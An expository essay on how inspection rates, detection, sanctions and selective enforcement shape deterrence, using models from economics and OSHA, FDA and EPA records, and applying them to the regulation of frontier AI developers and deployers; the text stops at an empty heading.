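# Limited regulators, selective enforcement and the oversight of AI

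## Inspection, deterrence and the shortage of inspectors

A regulatory inspection is an official's examination of a firm's premises, records or systems to see whether the firm follows the rules. Governments inspect workplaces, mines, drug factories and sources of pollution, and some have begun to set up bodies that examine artificial intelligence (AI) systems and the companies behind them. Many agencies have far fewer inspectors than firms to inspect, so they have to choose which firms to visit, how often and how thoroughly, and most firms may go uninspected in a given year. Those choices considerably affect how risky breaking the rules looks to a firm, even one that has never been inspected.

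### What happens in an inspection

The OECD's *Regulatory Enforcement and Inspections* (2014), guidance for governments from an association of mostly wealthy countries, uses "inspection" to mean any visit or check that authorised officials make on products, premises, activities or documents. A 2016 fact sheet from OSHA, the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration, describes the steps of a site visit. Inspectors normally arrive without notice, although the employer can insist on a warrant. They explain why the agency picked this workplace, walk through the relevant parts of it with representatives of the employer and the workers, talk to employees in private and read the injury records. Before leaving, they discuss their findings with the employer.

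After an inspection, OSHA may issue a citation, but it must do so within six months of the violation. The citation describes the rule at issue, lists any proposed fine and sets a deadline for correcting the hazard. If the employer contests it within 15 working days, the case goes to an independent review commission. The two sides can also settle, and OSHA's policy is to reduce fines for small employers and for those that act in good faith.

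In *Inspections Yield Valuable Results, Regardless of Classification*, Rogers, writing as an associate commissioner of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), describes a similar gap between what inspectors find and what happens as a result. An FDA investigator may leave the firm a written list of observations, but the list is not a ruling. The agency later reviews the full report and classifies the inspection as no action, voluntary action or official action indicated. Rogers argues for the value of inspections but calls each one "a snapshot in time", since a clean result describes the plant as the investigator saw it that week.

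Some inspections are programmed, meaning the agency schedules them under its own plan, as the FDA does with its periodic surveillance inspections. Others follow a complaint, an accident or a referral from another agency. The difference matters for deterrence because a firm whose violations leave no visible trace will rarely prompt a complaint, so only a programmed inspection is likely to reach it.

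### Specific and general deterrence

Silberman (2000), in *Does Environmental Deterrence Work?*, defined deterrence as motivating people to conform to legal or social norms through fear of actual or perceived consequences. Specific deterrence is the effect of an inspection or penalty on the firm that receives it, and general deterrence is its effect on other firms.

An agency short of inspectors relies heavily on general deterrence. According to Silberman, a lawyer at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the agency made fewer than 22,000 inspections in a very good year and the states made about 146,000 more, for nearly eight million regulated entities. At most about 2% of the entities were therefore inspected, and the rest could respond only to what they heard about or feared.

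Much of the early evidence comes from paper mills, and Shimshack (2007) reviewed it for the EPA in *Monitoring, Enforcement, & Environmental Compliance*. Magat and Viscusi (1990) followed 77 large American mills and found evidence of specific deterrence: inspections cut the average discharge of oxygen-depleting waste by as much as 20% in the following quarter. Shimshack and Ward (2005), with data on 217 mills, found that one additional fine cut the violation rate across a whole state by about two-thirds in the following year. Nearly all of that drop came from mills other than the one fined. In the second year the reduction was about 27%. These effects are large, but they come from a single industry of big plants with easily measured discharge, and they may overstate the effect of enforcement on small firms with vaguer obligations.

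Surveys of managers suggest that general deterrence works less through fear than its name implies. Thornton, Gunningham and Kagan (2005) surveyed 233 firms in eight industries and found that 89% of respondents could recall some enforcement action against another firm, and 63% had taken some environmental action after learning of one. Yet respondents often could not recall the size of the penalty. From the survey and a companion set of interviews, the researchers concluded that another firm's fine works mostly as a reminder or a reassurance.

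Silberman describes a similar case. In 1999 the EPA's New England office advertised a workshop on environmental compliance to the region's more than 350 colleges and universities, and fewer than 40 people replied. On March 10 the office brought a penalty action against the University of New Hampshire and wrote to the president of every school about it. It then received more than 330 requests to attend. Penalising one university helped the office get the attention of most of the others, but the letters also encouraged attendance, and attending a workshop is not the same as obeying the law.

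### The chance of punishment

Three rates determine how likely a violating firm is to face punishment in a given year. The coverage rate is the share of regulated firms or sites that the agency inspects in a year. The detection rate is the chance that an inspection finds a violation that is there. The sanction rate is the chance that the agency punishes a violation once it has found one. The chance of punishment is their product:

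$$\text{chance of punishment} = \text{coverage rate} \times \text{detection rate} \times \text{sanction rate}$$

Suppose an agency inspects every firm once a year, but its inspectors find only 5% of violations and the agency punishes half of those they find. A violator's chance of punishment is 1 × 0.05 × 0.5, or 2.5%, even though every firm is inspected. If the agency punished every violation it found, the chance would rise only to 5%, because the product of the three rates can never exceed the lowest of them.

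Whether more visits would help depends on why inspectors miss violations. If they miss them by chance, two independent visits a year would find 9.75% of violations, nearly double the 5% found by one. If they do not know where to look or cannot get the right records, a second visit will miss the same violations.

Illegal logging supplies a real and bleaker sum. CIFOR's *Crime pays*, an article from the Center for International Forestry Research, summarises work by Akella and Cannon (2004) on the enforcement of environmental law. In Papua, Indonesia, police detected about 3% of the ships carrying illegal timber, and 80% of those caught paid no fine. A shipper's chance of paying was therefore about 0.6%. Since a typical fine was around $1,000, fines cost an average of about $6 a shipload, against profits of up to $100,000. (The 3% combines coverage and detection, since it is a share of all the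 illegal ships.)

The sanction rate seems to matter even where inspectors visit and find violations. A systematic review of 43 studies of workplace safety policy, reported by the Association of Workers' Compensation Boards of Canada (AWCBC), found strong evidence that inspections with penalties reduce injuries and that inspections without penalties do not. Shimshack and Ward similarly found that notices of violation had little influence on paper mills when no fine came with them. Magat and Viscusi's finding that inspections reduced discharges is somewhat at odds with this, unless the mills took an inspection as a warning that a fine might follow.

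The formula assumes, for simplicity, that violators are as likely as other firms to be inspected. An agency that uses risk-based targeting, choosing whom to inspect by estimating likely violation or harm, should inspect a larger share of violators than of firms overall, though it could inspect a smaller share if its estimates are bad. The formula also leaves out everything about a punishment except its likelihood. Silberman lists certainty, severity and speed as the accepted ingredients of a legal threat, and adds the violator's perception of all three as an arguable fourth. In Silberman's example, raising a fine from $100 to $1,000 will not deter firms that regard anything under $2,000 as petty cash.

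Detection is the hardest of the three rates to measure. An agency can count its inspections and penalties, but it cannot calculate what share of violations it found without knowing how many there were. The OECD warns governments against judging compliance from an agency's own figures. Few prosecutions may mean that firms obey the law, that the agency lacks inspectors, or that it is lax. And if targeting works, inspectors will find violations at a higher rate than they occur among all firms. The OECD recommends surveying a random, representative sample of businesses every few years. This corrects for the choice of firms, but an inspector who cannot recognise a violation will miss it even in a random sample.

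### Two senses of selective enforcement

Selective enforcement means acting against some violators and not others. The term covers two different situations. Sometimes an agency has too few staff to pursue every violator, so it has to choose which cases to pursue. The OECD regards this as normal, since agencies cannot inspect every business and, in its view, should not try. At other times, officials single out or spare particular firms for improper reasons, such as a bribe, a political connection or hostility to the owner's race. Lawyers generally regard this as an abuse of power.

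A single case may not reveal whether enforcement is biased. A factory owner who pays a fine while a competitor with the same fault pays nothing may have met a biased inspector, or may just have been unlucky. Showing bias requires a comparison with the people whom officials left alone. The US Supreme Court required such a comparison in 1996, when it held that defendants who allege racially selective prosecution must show that the government declined to prosecute similarly situated suspects of other races.

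Rationing inspections also makes favouritism harder to detect, because an agency that can visit only a few firms always has an innocent explanation for not visiting the rest. According to a CIFOR article, officials in the Selva Maya forest in Mexico never bothered the big wildlife traffickers but occasionally went after poor farmers. The article describes environmental enforcement officials in general as badly paid, badly equipped and often corrupt, so scarce resources and favouritism may well both have played a part.

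The two senses also have different consequences for deterrence. An average chance of punishment of 2% could mean 2% for every violator, or 4% for half of them and 0% for the half with connections in the ministry. In the second case, the connected half have no reason to comply, however many inspectors the agency hires.

### Few developers, many deployers

An AI overseer has to watch both frontier developers and deployers. Frontier developers are the few companies that train the most capable AI models. Deployers are organisations that use an AI system in their own work, such as a bank that scores loan applications or an employer that screens job candidates. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an overseer can make 200 inspections a year and has 10 developers and 100,000 deployers to watch. It could inspect every developer once a year with 10 inspections. The remaining 190 would reach 0.19%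 of the deployers, so each deployer could expect an inspection about once every 526 years.

Safety regulators in the United States differ widely in how often they inspect. The law requires the Mine Safety and Health Administration to inspect each underground mine at least four times a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Safety Agencies Show No Signs of Relaxing Enforcement for 2026*. *Navigating the OSHA Enforcement Gap as Inspector Levels Hit Record Lows* (Gaulin, 2026) reports a trade union federation's estimate that federal OSHA, with 618 inspectors, would need 191 years to visit every workplace once.

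Frontier developers resemble the mines in this respect, and the main doubt is whether regulators would detect their violations. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that regulators may know much less than the companies they oversee, which makes it harder to write rules and to enforce them day to day. Overseeing a small number of firms can still be a lot of work. The same paper notes that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, employs 30 people and concentrates almost entirely on one class of risk, that from frontier models acting as agents.

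Third-party auditors may do some of the checking. These are private bodies that systematically check a firm's claims or conduct against a standard, on behalf of a regulator, the public or the firm itself. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) identifies a central difficulty, which is that such audits must be rigorous enough to convince sceptics while keeping up with an industry that changes very fast. It suggests, among other things, that a second auditor with the same access should sometimes repeat the first one's work. Anything that only the second auditor finds is something the first one missed, so the comparison would give at least a rough estimate of the detection rate, although it would not reveal violations that both missed.

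The threat of sanctions is also weak, at least for now. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) counted eleven jurisdictions with a body that evaluates AI. Of these bodies, only the European AI Office could act on its findings. An evaluator without such powers can still publish its findings or pass them to a body that can act, but it cannot impose sanctions itself.

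Any plausible number of inspectors would visit only a small fraction of deployers each year, so regulators would have to rely mainly on general deterrence, which works only if deployers hear about penalties and think the same could happen to them. Shimshack judged that the research suggested, without settling the matter, that a regulator's reputation for toughness fades with time and has limited reach. The New England colleges had a great deal in common with the University of New Hampshire, but a hospital may not think a bank's fine over its lending software is relevant to it. A frontier developer, by contrast, would be inspected every year, and after a few inspections it will have its own idea of how much the inspectors miss.

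Mathematical models can show what enforcement rates and penalties would deter a firm that weighs costs in a given way. Agency records can supply actual coverage and sanction rates, but seldom detection rates. Randomised trials and natural experiments can show what an extra inspection or penalty changed. Tests of targeting can show whether agencies chose the firms most worth visiting, and studies of bias can show whether improper motives affected the choice. Inquiries into failed inspections can show what inspectors overlooked, because a disaster or scandal later exposed it. The short record of AI oversight bodies can show which powers they hold and which they have used so far.

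## Mathematical models of when a possible inspection deters

Economists usually model enforcement by assuming that a firm compares what it would gain by breaking a rule with what it would expect to lose. The simplest models take the inspection rate as given. In later ones, the regulator reacts to the firm, or the firm gradually learns what kind of regulator it faces. Whether a bigger fine can make up for a shortage of inspectors depends on the model.

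### Becker's condition

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, assumed that people commit an offence when they expect more from it than from using the same time and resources elsewhere. For a firm that cares only about its average profit, this becomes a short condition. The firm complies when

$$g < p \times F$$

where $g$ is its gain from violating, $F$ is the penalty and $p$ is the chance of punishment, the product of the coverage, detection and sanction rates. Put another way, the chance of punishment has to exceed $g/F$.

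At one OSHA visit every 191 years, an ordinary American workplace has about a 0.52% chance of a visit in any year. OSHA's maximum fine for a serious violation is roughly $16,000, so the expected fine is about $84 a year, even if every visit uncovers the violation and ends in the full penalty. An employer who saves $5,000 a year by leaving a machine unguarded would comply only if the fine exceeded $955,000. This calculation understates the chance of a visit for some employers, since a complaint or an accident can bring an inspector much sooner. But even a tenfold increase in visits would leave the expected fine well below the $5,000 saved.

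Suppose an AI provider has a turnover of €10 billion and saves €30 million by not complying. A fine of 3% of turnover, the ceiling that the EU AI Act sets for providers of general-purpose AI models, would be €300 million, so the chance of punishment must exceed 10% to deter the provider. If the regulator inspects the provider every year and punishes half the violations it finds, its inspectors need to find more than 20% of violations. If they find only 5%, the expected fine is €7.5 million, a quarter of what the provider saves. If the regulator typically imposes a third of the maximum fine, the chance of punishment has to exceed 30%.

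Since only the product of $p$ and $F$ matters to such a firm, a regulator could halve its inspections, double its fines and deter exactly as much. Catching offenders uses up police and court time, whereas a fine only moves money from one party to another. Becker therefore concluded that if offenders are indifferent to risk, the cheapest policy combines an enormous penalty with a chance of punishment close to zero.

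The conclusion depends on offenders' attitude to risk. Becker showed that people who like risk respond more to a higher chance of conviction than to a proportionate rise in the penalty, while people who dislike risk respond more to the penalty. The studies of serious crime that he cited mostly found that the chance of conviction had the larger effect. Companies may respond differently, but there is some evidence from mines. *Regulation enforcement*, a study of mining data from 2004 to 2009, found that mines did not improve safety when penalties rose and inspection rates stayed the same, but had significantly fewer accidents when inspections increased under the higher penalties. This is consistent with Becker's condition, because the higher penalties alone may have left the expected fine below the cost of safety, but it is still discouraging for an agency that hopes to replace inspections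 with fines.

### A regulator that cannot commit

Becker's condition treats the inspection rate as fixed, but a regulator can change it. Suppose an inspection costs the regulator $k$ and catching a violator is worth $b$ to it, where $b$ is greater than $k$. Suppose also that an inspection always finds a violation if there is one, and that the firm and the regulator each decide without knowing what the other will do.

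If the regulator were sure that the firm would comply, it would save money by not inspecting. A firm sure of no inspection would violate, a regulator sure of a violation would inspect, and a firm sure of an inspection would comply. One side always has a reason to change its choice, so no pair of definite choices is stable, and in equilibrium both sides have to be unpredictable.

Let $q$ be the chance of an inspection and $v$ the chance of a violation. The firm is willing to go either way only if its gain equals its expected fine, and the regulator only if an inspection is just worth its cost:

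$$g = qF \;\Rightarrow\; q = \frac{g}{F}, \qquad\qquad vb = k \;\Rightarrow\; v = \frac{k}{b}$$

With the AI provider's figures, the inspection rate is 30/300, or 10%. If an inspection costs €1 million and catching a violation is worth €20 million to the regulator, the violation rate is 1/20, or 5%. Doubling the fine to €600 million lowers the inspection rate to 5% but leaves the violation rate at 5%. The larger fine deters firms at first, but the regulator then finds fewer violations and cuts inspections until violating is as tempting as before.

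*Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap* (Lukyanov, 2026) derives the same property in a slightly richer one-period game, where inspectors can miss violations and a firm loses its gain when it gets caught. The fine still affects only the inspection rate, while the detection rate affects both the inspection rate and the violation rate. Adding a detection rate of 50% to the example above doubles the inspection rate to 20% and the violation rate to 10%, because each inspection is now half as likely to catch a violation. So a regulator in this position can reduce violations by making its inspections cheaper or better at detecting them, while a legislature that raises the fine mainly reduces how often the regulator inspects.

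A higher fine does reduce violations, however, if the agency keeps the fines it collects or its staff advance their careers through large cases, because the fine then becomes part of $b$. The mines study does not test this model, since it measured the effect of higher penalties at the old inspection rates, and in the game those rates would have fallen.

If the regulator can commit in advance to inspecting 10.1% of firms, whatever it expects to find, violating loses money on average and every firm complies. Violations fall from 5% to zero with almost the same number of inspections. Becker's trade of higher fines for fewer inspections also works again, because if the fine doubled, a commitment to inspect 5.1% of firms would be enough.

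The commitment is hard to keep when it works, because inspectors who visit only compliant firms find nothing year after year, and the finance ministry will eventually question whether they are needed. A legal minimum number of inspections, like the one for American underground mines, removes the agency's discretion to go below it. A published plan with randomly drawn targets might partly do the same. No commitment helps, however, if the agency lacks the staff to reach $g/F$.

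### Concentrating on a few firms at a time

A regulator with too few inspections to deter every firm may reduce violations by temporarily leaving some firms uninspected. Suppose there are 100 identical firms, each of which complies if its chance of inspection is at least 20%, and the regulator can make 10 inspections a year. If it spreads them evenly, each firm faces a 10% chance and all 100 violate. If it announces that this year it will inspect only a particular 50 firms, each of those faces a 20% chance and complies. Only the other 50, which face no inspection, violate.

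This works only if the regulator announces which 50 firms it has picked. If it keeps them secret, each of the 100 firms still puts its chance of inspection at 10%, and none complies. *Speeding, Tax Fraud, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2004) illustrates the point with traffic police. When police are few, telling drivers where they are is better, because it at least prevents speeding on those roads. When police are plentiful, or the fine is high relative to the benefit of speeding, secrecy is better, because drivers then slow down everywhere. The published version, *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (2006), applies the same reasoning to school examinations. Announcing exactly what the test will cover is better for pupils who find learning hard, because they would otherwise study very little.

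Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2010), in *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns*, used similar reasoning to explain why police forces alternate between ordinary patrols and short bursts of intense ones. In an earlier version, *Estimating Deterrence Effects Using Random Crackdowns* (2003), they defined crackdowns as temporary periods of especially heavy surveillance that police announce in advance. They showed that random crackdowns can be part of the best strategy for several police objectives, including minimising crime. Belgian police data on speeding supported some implications of the theory. Crackdowns also let researchers compare how the same drivers behave under heavier and lighter policing.

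How much a regulator gains by concentrating inspections depends on how firms differ. Suppose half of the 100 firms comply at a 5% chance of inspection and half need 20%, and the regulator cannot tell which is which. Spreading the 10 inspections evenly deters only the first half, so 50 firms comply. Concentrating them all on 50 firms also deters 50. The regulator does better by inspecting 33 firms at 20% and the other 67 at 5%, which takes just under 10 inspections. All of the 33 and about half of the 67 then comply, roughly 66 firms in total. A low background rate is therefore worth keeping during a crackdown if some firms are easily deterred. But if the thresholds at which firms comply are spread evenly between 0% and 20%, a 10% chance for every firm deters 50, the same number as concentrating on an announced 50, so concentrating gains nothing.

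A regulator of AI deployers could apply the idea by announcing that it will examine hiring software one year and lending software the next. The arithmetic leaves out two difficulties. The commitment problem would return, because once the announced firms are complying, inspectors would catch far more violators among the firms they have promised to leave alone. Firms may also comply in their announced year and relapse afterwards. How serious this is depends on the rule. A deployer can stop reviewing its software's decisions as soon as the crackdown ends, but one that had to replace a discriminatory model will probably keep the new one.

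### Watching past violators more closely

*Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted* (Harrington, 1988) tries to explain why American firms complied with environmental law much of the time, even though the EPA rarely pursued the violations it saw and its fines were small compared with the cost of complying. It argues that a firm stands to lose more than the immediate fine, because getting caught also changes how the agency treats it in future.

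The model has two groups of firms. In the first, inspections are rare and fines low. In the second, both are higher. A firm that gets caught in the first group moves to the second, and a firm that passes an inspection in the second has some chance of moving back. Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, supply a version with convenient numbers:

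| | Lightly watched group | Closely watched group |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of inspection each period | 20% | 50% |
| Fine if caught | 50 | 300 |
| Expected fine each period | 10 | 150 |
| Way out | Getting caught | 90% chance after passing an inspection |

Complying costs 200 a period, and firms value a cost next period at 90% of the same cost today. Under Becker's condition, no firm should ever comply, because 200 is more than both 150 and 10.

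A firm in the closely watched group that always violates faces an expected cost of 150 a period. It never leaves the group, so its total discounted cost is 1,500. If it instead complies while closely watched and goes back to violating after its release, its total discounted cost is 877 starting from the closely watched group and 599 starting from the lightly watched one. Release is therefore worth about 277 to the firm. Complying costs it 50 more than violating this period, but gives it a 45% chance of release (a 50% chance of an inspection times a 90% chance of moving afterwards), which is worth about 112 after discounting. So the firm complies, even though complying costs more than the expected fine. Economists call this effect leverage.

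With these numbers, leverage works for compliance costs up to about 352, more than double the expected fine. It disappears if the chance of release is too low. When passing an inspection brings only a 10% chance of release, the firm does better to keep violating indefinitely. An agency that never forgives a bad record would therefore lose most of the incentive it had created.

A drawback of the scheme is that the firm in the example complies only while it is under close watch, which is about 31% of the time. Friesen (2001), in *Targeting Enforcement to Improve Compliance with Environmental Regulations*, showed that sorting firms into two groups gains an agency nothing if it wants full compliance. A firm that always complies never enters the second group, so the threat of being sent there is irrelevant to it, and the fines and inspections in the first group must be enough on their own. Leverage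 therefore lets an agency get some compliance cheaply. That may be acceptable for many small sources of pollution, but it is poorly suited to a handful of frontier developers if a single violation could be very serious.

Friesen also found an arrangement that needs fewer inspections. The agency never inspects the first group and moves firms into the second at random, but still releases them only after they pass an inspection. With the example's compliance cost of 200, top fine of 300 and 31% compliance, it needs an inspection rate of only 30% in the second group, or about 9 inspections per 100 firms in each period. Cason and Gangadharan's numbers, which were not chosen to minimize inspections, require about 29. An announced crackdown on 31 firms, with no prospect of release, would require about 21. Friesen's scheme fails when the compliance target is high or complying is expensive relative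 to the fine, because then even inspecting every firm in the second group in every period is not enough.

Cason and Gangadharan tested the model on 114 American undergraduates, who each made 61 choices between complying and violating and were paid according to the results. In the closely watched group, at a compliance cost of 200, the theory predicts no violations when the chance of release is 90% and only violations when it is 10%. The students violated 37% of the time in the first case and 49% in the second, a rise of 12 percentage points where the theory predicts 100. They seem to have responded to the relative payoffs without switching sharply between choices. The researchers could explain this as ordinary error, which was rarer where mistakes cost more. Risk aversion did not help to explain it.

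According to Cason and Gangadharan, field data on paper mills and fuel storage sites also partly fit the model. Other explanations of the original puzzle remain open. Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, pointed out that Harrington's result relies heavily on the assumption that firms are identical and the agency knows their compliance costs, and showed that the result may fail without it. *Regulatory dealing revisiting the Harrington paradox* offers the alternative explanation that an agency tolerates some violations in exchange for better compliance elsewhere. Livernois and McKenna (1996), in *Truth or Consequences?*, added a requirement that firms report their own violations and found that, under plausible conditions, lower fines produce higher compliance. This is probably because a heavy fine gives a firm more reason to hide a problem that the regulator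 could otherwise order it to fix. It is therefore risky to infer from high compliance and low fines that an agency's targeting is working.

### What firms learn from silence

In all these models, firms know their chance of inspection. Firms facing a new regulator have to guess it, and one clue is whether any inspectors have turned up. Lukyanov models how firms make this guess.

The inspector is one of two types, and the firm does not know which. A constrained inspector can do only a few audits and does them at a low fixed rate. A functioning inspector chooses between low and high effort, and even at low effort it audits more often than the constrained one. The firm is also one of two types. It either is committed to complying or complies only when doing so is in its interest. Both sides see whether an audit takes place. An audit can miss a violation, but if it finds one, the relationship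 ends, as it would if the regulator removed the firm from the market.

In one of Lukyanov's numerical examples, a constrained inspector has a 2% chance of auditing in each period, and a functioning one at full effort has an 80% chance. The firm initially thinks the two are equally likely, so it expects an audit with a probability of 41%. The fine is four times the gain and an audit finds 90% of violations, so a firm that looks only at the current period benefits from violating if the chance of an audit is below about 22%. A period without an audit is more likely under a constrained inspector, so after one such period the firm's belief that the inspector is constrained rises, by Bayes' rule, from 50% to 83%. The chance of an audit it expects falls to 15%, and after a second period without an audit it falls to 5%.

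The inspector's capacity has not changed. It may be a functioning inspector that is trying as hard as it can and has had bad luck. Lukyanov's main theorem is that after a long enough run of missed audits, every firm that is not committed to complying will violate, while every functioning inspector makes its maximum effort. This holds in every equilibrium of the game, given certain conditions on payoffs and on how likely the firm is to be a committed complier. Lukyanov calls this a capacity trap. Being more willing to audit does not get the inspector out of the trap, because the firm doubts the inspector's ability, and each further missed audit increases that doubt.

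The run of missed audits needed to guarantee the trap can be very long, though. With the same numbers, the theorem guarantees it after 61 missed audits if the players value the next period half as much as the present one, after 575 if they value it at 90%, and after 9,892 if they value it at 99%. If a period is a year, the last two are of no practical interest. These figures are upper limits, and the trap can arrive much sooner. In a two-period example that Lukyanov solves exactly, one missed audit is enough. It raises the belief that the inspector is constrained from 72% to 89%, and the chance of an undetected violation in the second period is then 83%, compared with 12% if an audit takes place in the first period and finds nothing. The theorem therefore shows that a trap can happen, but gives little indication of how often it would.

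An audit that finds nothing has the opposite effect to silence, because it shows that the inspector can carry out an audit. A series of such audits will eventually move the firm's beliefs outside the range in which the theorem guarantees a trap. Lukyanov also compared systems with the same average audit rate and found that one with a higher minimum and a lower peak keeps expectations higher during silence. Under some further conditions it also reduces the total loss to society, but in the worked example the loss falls only from 12.96 to 12.94, which gives little reason to reorganise an agency.

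Missed audits seem especially damaging in a new regulator's first years. Lukyanov shows that a missed audit lowers the audit rate a firm expects by the variance of the firm's beliefs about that rate, divided by the probability of no audit. Firms that know nothing about a regulator have widely spread beliefs, so a missed audit lowers their expectations more than it would if the agency had a long record. Under the model, a new regulator with ten frontier developers to oversee would do better to carry out some audit of each in the first year than to audit one thoroughly and the other nine not at all. Publishing a list of completed audits, including those that found nothing, would also make sense, although the model contains only one firm and so doesn't show how much firms learn from each other's audits.

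Two of the model's assumptions make this advice less reliable. The model treats capacity as permanent, but a new agency is usually hiring, and a firm that knows this may reasonably give little weight to a first year with little enforcement. The model also treats the detection rate as fixed and known. A real firm that passes a hasty audit despite a serious violation in plain view learns that the auditors exist and that they are easy to fool, and the second lesson may weaken deterrence more than the first strengthens it.

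### Limits on what fines can do

The $F$ in these models is the fine that the firm actually pays. According to Cason and Gangadharan, many US states cap the penalty for an environmental violation, for example at $5,000 a day. Under that cap, a plant that saves $6,000 a day by switching off its filters gains $1,000 a day even if an inspector catches it every day. Becker's condition can't be met in this case, because $g/F$ is above 1 and the probability of punishment can't exceed 1.

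A firm's limited assets cap the fine in the same way. An AI start-up with €5 million in assets can lose at most €5 million, whatever the statute allows. If it stands to gain €1 million from a violation, the chance of punishment has to exceed 20% to deter it, and if it stands to gain €6 million, no fine will deter it. Becker noted that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when the penalty is harsh, in which case raising the penalty lowers the sanction rate and could even reduce the expected punishment. *Certainty of Punishment* suggests that financial threats may also crowd out other motives for complying, which would offset part of their effect.

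Regulators can get round some of these limits by threatening something other than a fine. In Lukyanov's model, a firm that gets caught loses its future profits as well as paying the fine, so the threat grows with the value of staying in business. Excluding a provider from a market could deter a profitable company in this way, but it would do much less to deter a start-up that expects to fail anyway.

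A firm may also have some control over its chance of punishment. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, model an AI vendor that decides how easy its system is to audit and how much to spend on reducing harm. The organisation that deploys the system can monitor it, but has less reason to do so if switching to another vendor is expensive, because it could do little with what it found. Penalties depend on evidence, much of which comes from the vendor. In equilibrium the vendor makes its system only as auditable as its customers' purchasing rules require, and it may then spend less on reducing harm than would be best for society, even though its paperwork is in order.

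In Burnat and Davidson's numerical example, the probability of harm is 0.37 when switching is expensive and nobody has independent audit rights. Making it easier to switch lowers this to 0.27, and adding strong independent audit rights lowers it to zero. The zero follows from the chosen numbers and is not a forecast. More generally, a bigger fine gives a vendor that controls the evidence a stronger reason to keep it out of reach. Their other remedy, liability that depends on the harm itself, avoids the problem of detection but again faces the problem of firms that cannot pay.

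Firms respond to the chance of punishment their managers believe they face, and managers can misjudge it. If the threshold is 10% and the true chance is 12%, managers who believe it is 5% will violate, and the regulator's extra two points of enforcement won't deter them until they get caught. Firms may also make errors like the undergraduates'. In the model of error that Cason and Gangadharan used, someone facing two equally good options picks each half the time. In the earlier example of 100 firms, announcing a group of 50 and inspecting them at exactly the 20% threshold would then yield about 25 compliant firms instead of 50. A regulator that expects such errors needs to inspect at a rate above the threshold, for instance by announcing 33 firms and inspecting them at 30%.

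Fines work worst when harm is irreversible, because the firm's condition for complying does not include the amount of harm. Suppose an AI provider saves €30 million by skipping a safety test before a release, and the untested release has a 1% chance of causing €100 billion in damage. Ignoring lawsuits, a slightly more than 10% chance of a €300 million fine deters the provider if it calculates correctly. If it miscalculates and skips the test, and the damage occurs, the fine covers 0.3% of the loss. A fine equal to the damage could never be collected, because it would be ten times the provider's annual turnover.

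The inspection game gives a rough idea of what prevention is worth in such a case. A regulator that valued a catch at €20 million tolerated a violation rate of 5%, because a €1 million inspection was not worthwhile below that rate. If a catch also averts an expected loss of €1 billion, which is 1% of €100 billion, that rate falls to about 0.1%. But the inspection averts the loss only if it takes place before the release and the inspectors have the power to stop the release.

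## Agency records: how OSHA, the FDA and the SEC choose whom to inspect

OSHA, the FDA and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, have much less control over their inspection rates than regulators do in economists' models. Those regulators each have one rate, which they can set as they like within their budgets. At the three agencies, inspectors first have to deal with complaints, accidents and applications for new drugs, and each agency plans its other inspections around the time left. All three choose those inspections by estimating risk. OSHA mostly uses injury rates that employers report, the FDA uses a model that ranks drug plants, and the SEC uses a list of warning signs.

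### Workplaces: emergencies first, then injury rates

OSHA sends inspectors first to cases of imminent danger, where a hazard could kill or seriously injure someone before ordinary enforcement could remove it. Deaths and severe injuries come next, then workers' complaints and referrals from other agencies. Programmed inspections normally come after these.

Outside construction, the main programmed scheme is Site-Specific Targeting. The current rules are in OSHA's *Site-Specific Targeting (SST)* (2025), a directive that took effect in May 2025 and expires after two years. The scheme covers workplaces with at least 20 employees and relies on Form 300A, an annual summary of injuries and illnesses that many employers must send to OSHA. The form yields a workplace's DART rate (for "days away, restricted or transferred"), which counts the cases serious enough to keep an employee off work or off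 their normal duties:

$$\text{DART rate} = \frac{\text{cases} \times 200{,}000}{\text{total hours worked}}$$

The 200,000 hours are roughly what 100 full-time employees work in a year. A warehouse with 50 full-time employees and four such cases has a rate of 8. In a workshop with 20 employees, a single case adds 5 points, so one piece of bad luck can change a small employer's record from safe to dangerous.

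OSHA draws up four lists from these reports. One contains workplaces with high DART rates in 2023, with separate cutoffs for manufacturing and other industries. Another contains workplaces whose rates were at least twice the national private-sector average in 2022 and rose every year from 2021 to 2023. The other two are random samples that cover employers who might escape inspection by under-reporting. One is drawn from workplaces with low reported rates, to check that the figures are true, and the other from employers that failed to send a required report.

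OSHA has good reason for these checks. The annual report on workplace deaths by the AFL-CIO, the main American federation of trade unions, describes under-reporting as widespread. The federation puts the true number of work-related injuries and illnesses in private industry at 5.0 to 7.5 million a year, according to Georgetown University's *Kalmanovitz practitioner fellow Debbie Berkowitz Quoted in AFL-CIO Report*. An employer that hides its injuries gets off the high-rate list but may be picked for the low-rate sample. Whether hiding them helps the employer depends on how large that sample is, and OSHA shares its lists only with its own offices and with states that run their own safety programmes.

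Software draws a batch of 5 to 50 workplaces at random from an OSHA area office's list. The office can visit them in any order but normally has to open an inspection at every one before it starts on the next batch, which makes it hard to skip an awkward employer quietly. These rules also let economists treat an earlier version of the scheme as a lottery. In principle each office must inspect every workplace on its list, but a regional administrator who is short of staff can authorise it to inspect fewer.

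OSHA removes from its inspection list employers it has admitted to its two recognition schemes for good safety management, and any workplace that has had a comprehensive inspection in the past 36 months. The 36-month rule applies whatever the inspection found, except to employers in OSHA's programme for severe violators. Most employers therefore get lighter scrutiny just for having been inspected, whereas in Harrington's model of leverage a firm has to pass the inspection. The rule spreads visits more widely, but it gives up an incentive to comply that OSHA could easily have created. Complaints and accidents can still bring an inspector back during the three years.

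The scheme is also small. It produced 652 inspections between April 2023 and December 2024, or about 390 a year. That is about 0.6 inspections a year for each of the 618 federal inspectors in the AFL-CIO's 2026 count. The scheme hardly changes an average employer's chance of a visit, although it may matter a good deal to an employer on the high-rate list.

OSHA considers the scheme effective because these inspections found more violations per visit, and a larger share of workplaces breaking some rule, than its other programmed inspections outside construction. But the rate of serious violations, those most likely to hurt someone, was about the same. The age of the data may partly explain this, because injuries from 2023 are to guide inspections until May 2027, by which time an employer may have replaced its machines or managers.

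### How to read "191 years"

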